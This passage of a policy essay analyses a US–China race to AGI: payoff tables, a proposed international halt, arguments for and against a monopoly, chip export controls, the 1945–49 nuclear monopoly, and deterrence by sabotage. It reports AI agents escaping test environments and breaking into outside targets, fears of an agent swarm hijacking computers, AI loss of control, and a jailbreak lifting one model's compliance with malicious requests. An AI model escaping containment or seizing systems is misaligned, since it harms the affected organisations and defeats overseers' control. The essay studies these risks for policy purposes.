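The argument depends on two assumptions that have become less plausible. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long and dangerous wait that racing could shorten. If AGI is only a few years away, racing saves much less time. She also assumes enough transparency for governments and rival companies to follow one another's progress, but competition tends to destroy that transparency, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

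Faster progress also makes mistakes about rivals larger. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a government that misjudges a rival's position by two months misjudges the length of task the rival's models can handle by a factor of about 1.5, or 2.2 if progress were twice as fast. The uncertain period would be shorter, but governments would know less during it. Kreps is probably right that secrecy and slow drift are a bad combination, but her argument is a better case for more openness at any pace than for a faster pace.

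Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, takes the opposite side in the same collection. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Outside testers once had some models for months before release, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. Brundage says better procedures explain only part of this change, since companies were still releasing models with problems they could easily have found. Companies don't always give in to competitive pressure, as Anthropic showed when it decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview.

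### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish government that expects to win. They first grant most of what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI may be near and could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. They then change the payoffs one step at a time, using numbers that are meant only to rank the outcomes.

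| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of racing's supporters | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects the several ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned AI might take control, but a group might also use an obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened rival might start a war. Society might break down under a series of shocks, or people might hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Solving alignment would deal with only the first. The others need laws, treaties and institutional changes, which AI can help with but can't speed up at will.

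Racing also weakens the safety research that is supposed to make it tolerable. A test that finds a dangerous tendency is useful only if the developer can then stop, and a developer in a race may feel unable to. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. AI assistants could make up for some of the lost time by speeding up safety research, but a company under pressure is likely to use most of them to make its models more capable.

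The second change rests on doubts about how large a lead a state needs to dominate its rivals. Very advanced AI might be enough to dominate a rival that has only today's systems but not one that is a single generation behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think rivals can stay that close fairly easily, because AI companies can't yet stop capable states from stealing their models. A government might also lose control of its own AI during a period of very rapid improvement, and then no one would have the advantage.

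So far, the argument doesn't show that a selfish country should hold back. Making the outcome worse when both countries race doesn't remove the prisoner's dilemma. Even in the third row of the table, a country that races does as well as a cautious one if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Caution becomes the better reply to caution only in the last row, where the value of neither racing rises from 3 to 5. Slightly lowering the value of winning alone would have had the same effect. But as it stands, the conclusion depends on cooperation being possible and worth a good deal, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explicitly decline to estimate how likely cooperation is. They also take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

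They reply that such certainty is unrealistic, partly because each country's behaviour affects the other's. A government that announces a race makes its rival less likely to be cautious, and so makes its own prediction come true. In the RAND game, its choice lowers $q$, the rival's readiness to be cautious. This seems to me the strongest point against racing as a first move, since a country can begin cautiously and speed up later, but if it begins by racing, it has trouble convincing anyone that it has stopped.

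Analysts disagree about whether the United States and China are already racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They trace the story of a race mainly to American sources, including technology companies with an interest in light regulation. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. This evidence covers only governments, and mostly their public actions. Companies in both countries are competing hard, and a secret state programme would leave few of the signs that Rendall and colleagues looked for. Still, American planners who treat it as established that China is racing are going beyond the evidence.

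Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into three: losing it, provoking a war, and losing control of AI altogether. They also argue that Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety depends on China letting the United States pull far enough ahead. An American government would then have to choose to use its lead for alignment, in which they say the Trump administration has shown little interest. A seven-month lead also doesn't leave much time for that work, and American officials couldn't tell exactly how much of the lead remained.

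### An agreed halt

If both sides would prefer mutual caution, they could try to make it binding. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. They argue that a halt by one country wouldn't last. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and if both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

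The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers can use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, four times the maximum under these limits. To enforce them, the coalition would track new chips, search for existing ones, and require owners to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each carries out $10^{15}$ useful operations a second (an assumed round figure), they would take about two years to reach the maximum of $10^{24}$ operations.

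The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would take $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, and developers could train it in secret. Limits on chips would therefore fail unless progress in methods slowed. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Many scientists would find that intolerable, and a state could abuse the power to watch them.

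Scher and colleagues admit that the halt has other drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and investors would lose money. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. A government that put the chance at 0.1% could reasonably refuse the halt, so the dispute is largely about the size of $c$.

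In the RAND game, an agreement can help even a government that thinks the danger is low, because penalties change the payoff from cheating. In the original prisoner's dilemma, rushing alone is worth 6 more than mutual caution. A penalty greater than 6 removes the temptation if every cheat is caught, but it must exceed 12 if inspectors catch only half. The penalty also has to take effect before the cheat wins. The proposal leaves existing chips in place, and a laboratory with the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s could in principle perform $10^{24}$ operations in about ten minutes, even at the rate assumed for the older H100s. Inspectors would therefore have to be on site all the time, as Scher and colleagues propose for the early years.

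Scher and colleagues' proposal may also have come too late to meet its aim of stopping development before AI could do much of the work of AI research. They warn that after that point governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this point was already close in late 2026, so a halt signed in 2027 might need rules on running existing models, which would be more intrusive and harder to check than limits on training.

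Neither Washington nor Beijing was close to accepting a halt when Scher and colleagues wrote, and they suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Those first steps make sense even for a government that rejects a halt. If each government knew roughly where the other's large groups of chips were, and could tell within weeks when a major training run had begun, either could remain cautious for longer before deciding that the other had started to race.

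## Deciding whether to seek a monopoly

Two powers can leave a race by agreeing to slow down, or one can win so thoroughly that the other has to stop. A monopolisation attempt is an effort by a state or company to become the only holder of the most capable AI. Few people openly call for one. Advocates usually ask for a commanding lead, which can be useful even while rivals keep working a year behind. A monopoly requires shutting those rivals out, and the measures that lengthen a lead may not achieve that.

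### The forms an attempt can take

The most ambitious way to seek a monopoly is a single national project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Congress would give the executive branch money and the power to sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies top priority among defence orders. Such a project needs companies that will cooperate, or laws that compel them to, and managers who can get rival teams to work together.

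Merging AI companies would speed up research by less than it increased their computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that 3.5 times the computing power gives a laboratory only about 1.9 times the research speed, because research is hard to divide. At that rate, three equal companies that pooled their chips would do research about 1.75 times as fast as each does alone. They might also try fewer approaches, and one spy could get access to all their work. China could respond by merging its own developers.

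Denying rivals chips and chipmaking equipment requires control of a supply chain that runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to these goods the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a strategy that pairs export controls with building more computing power at home and with partners. Denial fails if allied suppliers don't cooperate, if smugglers get the chips through, or if the rival rents chips abroad or learns to make its own.

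A leader can also close access to its models and research. It then has to guard its model weights, vet its staff and watch for customers distilling its models. Secrecy can fail even without theft, because a rival that knows something is possible will often work out how to do it. The United States stopped sharing nuclear research with Britain in 1946, but Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs, tested its own bomb in 1952.

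These measures lengthen a lead, but a rival that keeps working will eventually develop the same capabilities. To hold a monopoly, the leader has to use its early advantage to stop others, whether by threatening them, sabotaging their data centres or making them accept inspections on its terms. Advocates of a large lead tend to be vaguest about this step, which requires an advantage large enough to overcome rivals' resistance, a government willing to use it, and intelligence good enough to find hidden projects.

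### The case for a commanding lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to become deeply involved in building AGI by 2027 or 2028, and thought it should. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a military advantage as complete as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He wanted a lead of about two years so that part of it could be spent on alignment work, because a country only two months ahead would have to rush through the period when AI is rapidly improving itself. He argued that the United States could also use such a lead to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology.

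Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, calls for a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the future Anthropic hopes for, American companies release models in 2028 that are as big a jump as Mythos Preview was, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to repair their networks, win customers abroad, set rules for AI and negotiate with Beijing from strength. Anthropic's main fear about a Chinese lead is repression, because authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and powerful AI may remove that limit.

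The range of 12 to 24 months covers a large difference in capability. At the pace METR measured in November, a leader 12 months ahead would have models that handle tasks about ten times as long as the follower's can. With a 24-month lead, the tasks would be about a hundred times as long. With the seven-month lead of late 2026, they were about four times as long.

Anthropic also argues that a wide lead makes competition safer, because companies and governments under less pressure can take more care. It cites US government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that safety practices differ. But a longer American lead would make Chinese models less capable at any given date without improving their safeguards.

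In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shifted his emphasis with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slowing down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on limits, and that their governments then seek coordination with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers spent it on alignment. But according to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he also said democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

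For Amodei, the lead provides time for caution, but a seven-month lead provides only seven months, well short of the year or two he wanted. This is partly why he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He kept both aims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Amodei wants authoritarian states not to build powerful AI first, which is compatible with their building it later, so it would be unfair to call this a bid for a monopoly.

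| Advocate | Lead wanted | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | About two years | Time to make superintelligence safe, then to set terms for others |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | One to three years | Overwhelming military superiority |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Setting rules for AI, defending networks, bargaining with Beijing |
| Amodei, September 2026 | At least as long as any slowdown, ideally a year or two | Alignment research without falling behind China |

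Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also treats a longer lead as a way to gain time and bargaining power. Others doubt that any achievable lead would provide enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the current US lead. Lifland would pause AI research soon and try hard for a deal with China. He would resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing. The dispute is about how hard alignment is. A monopoly might provide enough time if alignment takes two years, but even the lead Aschenbrenner describes would be too short if it takes ten.

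### The case against

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that racing for a monopoly is most dangerous when winning would be worth most. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would let its holder dominate everyone else. If they are right, a rival that saw this coming would have strong reason to stop the leader, by war if necessary. A system able to overpower a nuclear state might also overpower the people who built it. Anyone who did control it could govern without much regard for voters, courts or soldiers.

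They conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, in which each races mainly because it fears that the other will. This is essentially the RAND game with a high shared cost. The argument is very strong against anyone who expects total dominance. It is weaker against a government that expects a large but limited advantage, because such a government can want to be ahead without expecting its rival to go to war over it. A trust dilemma also requires both governments to see the danger, and outsiders know little about what Chinese leaders believe.

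Bauschard suggests that an overwhelming American lead might convince Beijing that it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they thought American companies were close to AGI. He also finds Amodei's essay inconsistent, because it warns that AI may escape human control but treats AI as an obedient weapon of the state when discussing China. Amodei could reply that he fears both outcomes and doesn't know which will happen. Still, anyone who wants to increase the military value of AGI should also consider the chance of losing control of it.

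The danger at home would exist even if China did nothing. Anthropic's point about enforcers applies to every government, including an elected one. If officials no longer need thousands of people to carry out an order, those people can no longer stop it by refusing. A merged national project would give a president and a few executives abilities that nobody else in the country could match. While several companies are at a similar level, Congress, the courts and the press can at least get comparable AI from another company.

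A private monopoly would be no better. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei himself has named AI companies as a risk because of the power they hold. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow while preparing to go public. Some Chinese researchers share this worry. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it that way. Liu also feels trapped, because other companies' models would make his skills obsolete even if he stopped working.

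### The argument as a chain

A bid for monopoly succeeds only if four things all happen. The lead has to hold, rivals have to fail to disrupt the attempt, the AI has to stay under its owner's control, and the advantage has to turn into dominance. Suppose the chances are 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. These numbers are purely illustrative. The chance of success is then

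$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.084,$$

or about 8%. Someone much more optimistic, who gives every link 0.85, gets 52%. Each link can look likely while the whole is close to a coin toss.

It is more useful to see where the other 92% goes.

| How the attempt ends | Chance | Result for the leader | Result for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead disappears | 40% | Rivalry continues | Rivalry continues |
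| The rival disrupts the attempt | 30% | Theft, delay or war | Independence, perhaps after a war |
| The leader loses control of its AI | 9% | Disaster | Disaster |
| The advantage falls short of dominance | 12.6% | A strong position among rivals | A weaker position, but independence |
| Monopoly | 8.4% | Dominance | Subjection |

The last link has the lowest probability, so improving it raises the chance of monopoly the most. If dominance were certain to follow, the chance of success would rise from 8.4% to 21%. But the leader should probably care most about keeping control of its AI. On these numbers, it is slightly more likely to lose control than to dominate the world, however good its lead and defences are, because the comparison depends only on the last two links. Raising the chance of keeping control from 70% to 90% would increase the chance of success only to 10.8%, but would cut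 the chance of disaster from 9% to 3%.

Disruption matters most to the rival. If the rival does nothing to disrupt the leader's attempt at a monopoly, the chance of subjection rises to 16.8% and the chance that the leader loses control rises to 18%. A 50% chance of disrupting the attempt halves both. A rival that believed these figures would accept considerable risk to interfere, and the threat of sabotage might deter the leader from trying.

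Strengthening one link can also weaken another. Suppose the leader cuts safety work, which raises its chance of holding its lead to 80% but lowers its chance of keeping control to 50%. Its chance of monopoly falls only slightly, to 8%, but its chance of disaster more than doubles, to 20%. A larger lead may also frighten the rival into acting sooner. Any AI powerful enough to make dominance likely would presumably be harder to control, as Katzke and Futerman's argument implies.

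Events in 2026 suggest that 0.7 may be too high an estimate for control. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into targets including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Developers will presumably get better at controlling their systems, but the systems needed to win a monopoly would be far stronger than those agents.

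The chain tests for a monopoly, but a lead can be worth having without one. Anthropic calls the competition a continuing contest with no finish line. On that view, the outcome in the fourth row of the table is decent, and a government can aim for it without trying to stop anyone. Better security, more computing power and more safety research help in several rows, while forcibly stopping a rival helps only in the last.

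Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, so even with equally good models it could run nine times as many AI workers. If China used half of its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else. Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow its research for safety, though he warns that its lead is illusory while others can steal its models. If he is right, the United States can get much of what advocates of a monopoly want without having one.

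### What chip controls have and haven't slowed

US export controls on chips are the closest thing to a test of whether a country can keep its lead by denying technology to a rival. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the country must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip just inside the limits, and DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on 2,048 of them. Washington extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023. It later stopped sales of another weakened chip, the H20, allowed them again within months, and in December 2025 agreed to let China buy the much stronger H200. Brussels Report, a commentary site, notes that the newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.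 Because the rules have changed so often, it is hard to tell how well denial works.

The controls seem to have slowed China's access to computing power. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese manufacturers can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and they struggle to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

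Chinese executives have admitted the shortage of computing power, which is better evidence than American claims about it. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the bans on advanced chips were. A vice-president at Tencent's cloud business made a similar complaint in 2025. But some of the gap would exist even without the controls, because Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are also short of capital, as Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026.

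The controls haven't produced a similar gap in models. The lag was only about seven months despite a ninefold difference in computing power, partly because Chinese developers found ways around the rules. Anthropic mentions federal charges against three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over $2.5 billion of servers diverted to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted by 369 to 22 to extend the law to remote use, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. The lag is also short because computing power has diminishing returns and the follower can learn from the leader's results.

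Both advocates and critics can cite this evidence. China might have caught up without the controls, though nobody can test that. Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to compound into an advantage in methods, so the effect may also grow. By late 2026, however, the controls had put China at a disadvantage without shutting it out.

China responded to the controls partly by spending heavily on its own chip industry. Anthropic points out that the main programmes began years before the controls, but the controls also gave Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei, and Meituan trained LongCat without American chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 even though Washington allowed it. A leader that denies chips to a rival also risks having the rival restrict supplies in return. Beijing restricted exports of gallium, germanium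 and rare earths, on which many foreign factories depend, and suspended some of the harshest measures only as part of a truce late that year.

Seeking a monopoly also makes it harder to persuade rivals to cooperate. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called Amodei's views on China "hostile" and "groundless". State media have their own reasons for saying this, but Amodei was asking China to trust a safety plan that included weakening its AI industry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the curbs partly to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins. A Chinese official who shares that belief will see the curbs as an attempt to make China lose.

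Whether the US lead over China would survive a slowdown in American progress depends on how much of China's progress is its own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the capability China develops with its own chips, talent and data from the capability it derives from the United States. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because China would have weaker models and methods to copy.

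The earlier model of the gap shows how much this matters. Suppose the leader makes 1.5 months of ordinary progress each month and the gap, $g$, is steady at 5 months. In the first case, the follower makes 1.0 on its own and gains $0.1g$ from spillovers. In the second, it makes 0.5 on its own and gains $0.2g$. Today the two cases look identical. If the leader halves its speed to 0.75, the first follower overtakes it after 11 months, while the second never does, and the gap settles at 1.25 months. Amodei's rule that a leader can slow only by the size of its lead is about right in the first case and too strict in the second. A government could learn which case it is in by cutting spillovers before slowing its own companies and watching whether the gap widens.

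### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The atomic bomb is the best historical test of the last link, turning an advantage into dominance. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American lead, measured the way people now measure leads in AI, was 49 months.

The Americans tried to prolong their nuclear monopoly by denying other states uranium. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's supply, especially the rich ore of the Belgian Congo. Its chairman, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that it controlled nearly all of the world's high-grade ore and that the Soviet Union had little uranium. But Soviet troops had seized more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, which Soviet scientists later estimated saved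 them about a year. The Soviet government then mined poorer ore in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia with huge numbers of workers, many of them forced. Control of the best ore made a bomb more expensive but did not stop a state willing to commit the money and labour. Older and smuggled chips may now help states cut off from the best AI chips in a similar way.

Secrecy also failed to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed the American design.

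American estimates of Soviet progress varied widely. Groves thought a Soviet bomb might take up to 20 years. In June 1945 the Franck Report, by scientists on the project in Chicago, warned that Soviet physicists could retrace American steps within a few years. The scientists were right, probably because they judged what physicists could do, while Groves counted on shortages of uranium and industrial skill to slow the Soviets. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, although an American aircraft had already collected fallout from the test.

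The United States also tried to turn its lead into a lasting settlement. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onwards, and no country could veto punishments for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it then failed in the Security Council. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he would probably have rejected any terms that left him behind. But the plan also required the Soviet Union to accept inspectors and stop work while the United States kept its weapons. An American offer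 to discuss AI safety while keeping the chip controls has the same weakness.

America's atomic monopoly did little to force the Soviet Union to change its behavior. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. During the blockade President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they couldn't carry atomic bombs, and the airlift saved the city instead. The United States had about 9 atomic bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war to force Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy, but Truman's government never made that threat. The monopoly may have deterred an attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin intended one.

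The first three links of the chain held. The lead lasted four years, the Soviet Union stole secrets but didn't stop the programme, and the bombs stayed under American control. The last link still failed. Wu (2022) gives a general reason in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*: turning a breakthrough into power takes time, and meanwhile a rival needs only enough strength to resist. More than six years passed between the discovery of fission and the first test, and the Red Army was strong enough to rule out occupation even before Stalin had a bomb.

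A planner shouldn't set the fourth link close to zero based on one case. Atomic bombs were useful for little except threats, and a democracy found it hard to threaten millions of people over anything less than survival. AI can break into networks, design weapons and enrich its owner without killing anyone, so a government might use its advantage. A company can also copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owns, while bombs were built a few at a time. And AI can help build its successor, which a bomb couldn't do. These differences make an AI lead more dangerous to a rival than an atomic lead of the same length was in 1947.

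Other differences between AI and nuclear weapons weaken the case for seeking a monopoly. A thief who copied a bomb's design still had to build factories and find uranium, but anyone with enough chips can run stolen model weights. The American nuclear lead was about seven times as long as the American AI lead in late 2026. The Soviet Union also had no nuclear weapons in 1945, while China has hundreds. The United States could use an AI monopoly to dictate terms to Beijing only if it could also neutralise those weapons and Chinese leaders believed that it could.

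## Responding to a rival's bid for monopoly

A government that thinks its rival is about to take a decisive lead has six broad options. It can speed up its own work, copy the leader's, form a coalition, bargain for access, threaten to disrupt the leading project, or accept second place. Most of the debate since 2025 has been about disruption, because a credible threat might prevent a monopoly without anyone winning the race but might also start a war.

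| Option | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | The United States and China | The leader may hurry too |
| Copy | Anyone, for released models; states with strong intelligence services, for secret ones | The leader can stop releasing models and guard them better |
| Form a coalition | Mainly middle powers, which have some weight but no realistic chance of leading in AI | Agreement is slow, and a superpower can win members over one at a time |
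| Bargain for access | Allies, and states with chips, energy or markets to offer | The supplier can withdraw access |
| Threaten disruption | The United States, China and Russia, and perhaps France and Britain | The threat may lead to war |
| Accept second place | Everyone | It is disastrous if the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage |

China could speed up by pooling its firms' chips, but Parrack estimates that it has only a ninth of America's computing power. Copying takes less computing power. In 2026 open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, so even a state with no AI industry could download a model close to the frontier. But a leader that wanted a monopoly would stop releasing its best models, and distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. Theft would then be the only way to copy, and the thief would still need enough chips to run the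 stolen model.

Accepting second place looks better if AGI brings power slowly. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, and that AGI might cost more than the alternatives for some tasks. RAND finds that modest advantages in resilience could let countries that lose the race to advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition. A government that believes this can spend on adoption and defence. But it has to choose before it can test that belief, and if it is wrong, it may be too late to change course.

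### The case for threatening disruption

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers won't accept a rival gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them. These might include a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once, or defences that stop its nuclear missiles. Rivals couldn't rely on a promise that the state would use the technology peacefully. They would also be in danger if it lost control of its AI, so they have a reason to stop the project whether or not they think alignment will succeed. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in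 ASI Deterrence* likewise argues that, for China, a misaligned American superintelligence would be no better than an obedient one.

In a later defence of the paper, Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, say that rivals also have the means to interfere. They say frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the best chips come through a fragile supply chain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore predict that states will disable any project that threatens them, starting with covert operations and using physical attacks only as a last resort. If every state expects this, none will try for a monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

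*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals will sabotage a bid for monopoly regardless of what anyone writes about it, and proposes ways to make this less dangerous. Governments would tell one another in advance which activities would provoke them and how they would escalate, avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, and eventually allow inspections. It is possible to accept the prediction without the proposal, or the proposal without the prediction. Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, along with keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive.

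Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival has attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) treats American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a better analogy for MAIM. That example is less reassuring than it may seem, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons to retaliate with and Iran had none.

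### What the threat requires

A state that threatens a rival's project needs to know how far the project has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways to fail. A government might miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake ordinary work for a breakthrough and sabotage it needlessly. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a government that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer breakthroughs but attack by mistake more often.

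Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence about rivals makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist anyway. But a government that has publicly promised to act is under more pressure to act on weak evidence, since doing nothing would make its next threat less believable. The evidence would probably be weak, since even METR, working inside Anthropic, got only a rough estimate of the company's pace.

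The threat also needs a red line, a point beyond which a rival can expect interference. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. According to METR's findings, Anthropic had not yet crossed that line in late 2026. But a laboratory may cross it gradually, as people check less and less of the work. An analyst in Beijing would struggle to tell a laboratory where AI does 90% of the research from one where it does all of it, and the developer's own managers might disagree about which they were running.

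Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how destructive an attack would have to be. This is a fair point about ambiguity, but a blackout is obvious when it happens. With automated research, a rival has to work out both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it.

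How long a recursion takes matters as much. David Abecassis argues that it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja, answering him and other critics, reply that most projections put it at months to years. Suppose a rival needs three months to notice a recursion and another month to decide what to do. A six-month recursion would leave the rival two months to act, but a six-week one would end before the rival noticed it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that governments could choose an earlier red line if recursion is that fast, but an earlier line would forbid more ordinary research and so be harder to agree on.

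The strongest doubts are about whether a state could stop a rival's programme. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and another RAND colleague, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. It is a good objection to trying to end a programme in one blow, but a weaker one to a campaign to slow a programme down, which wouldn't need to hit every target.

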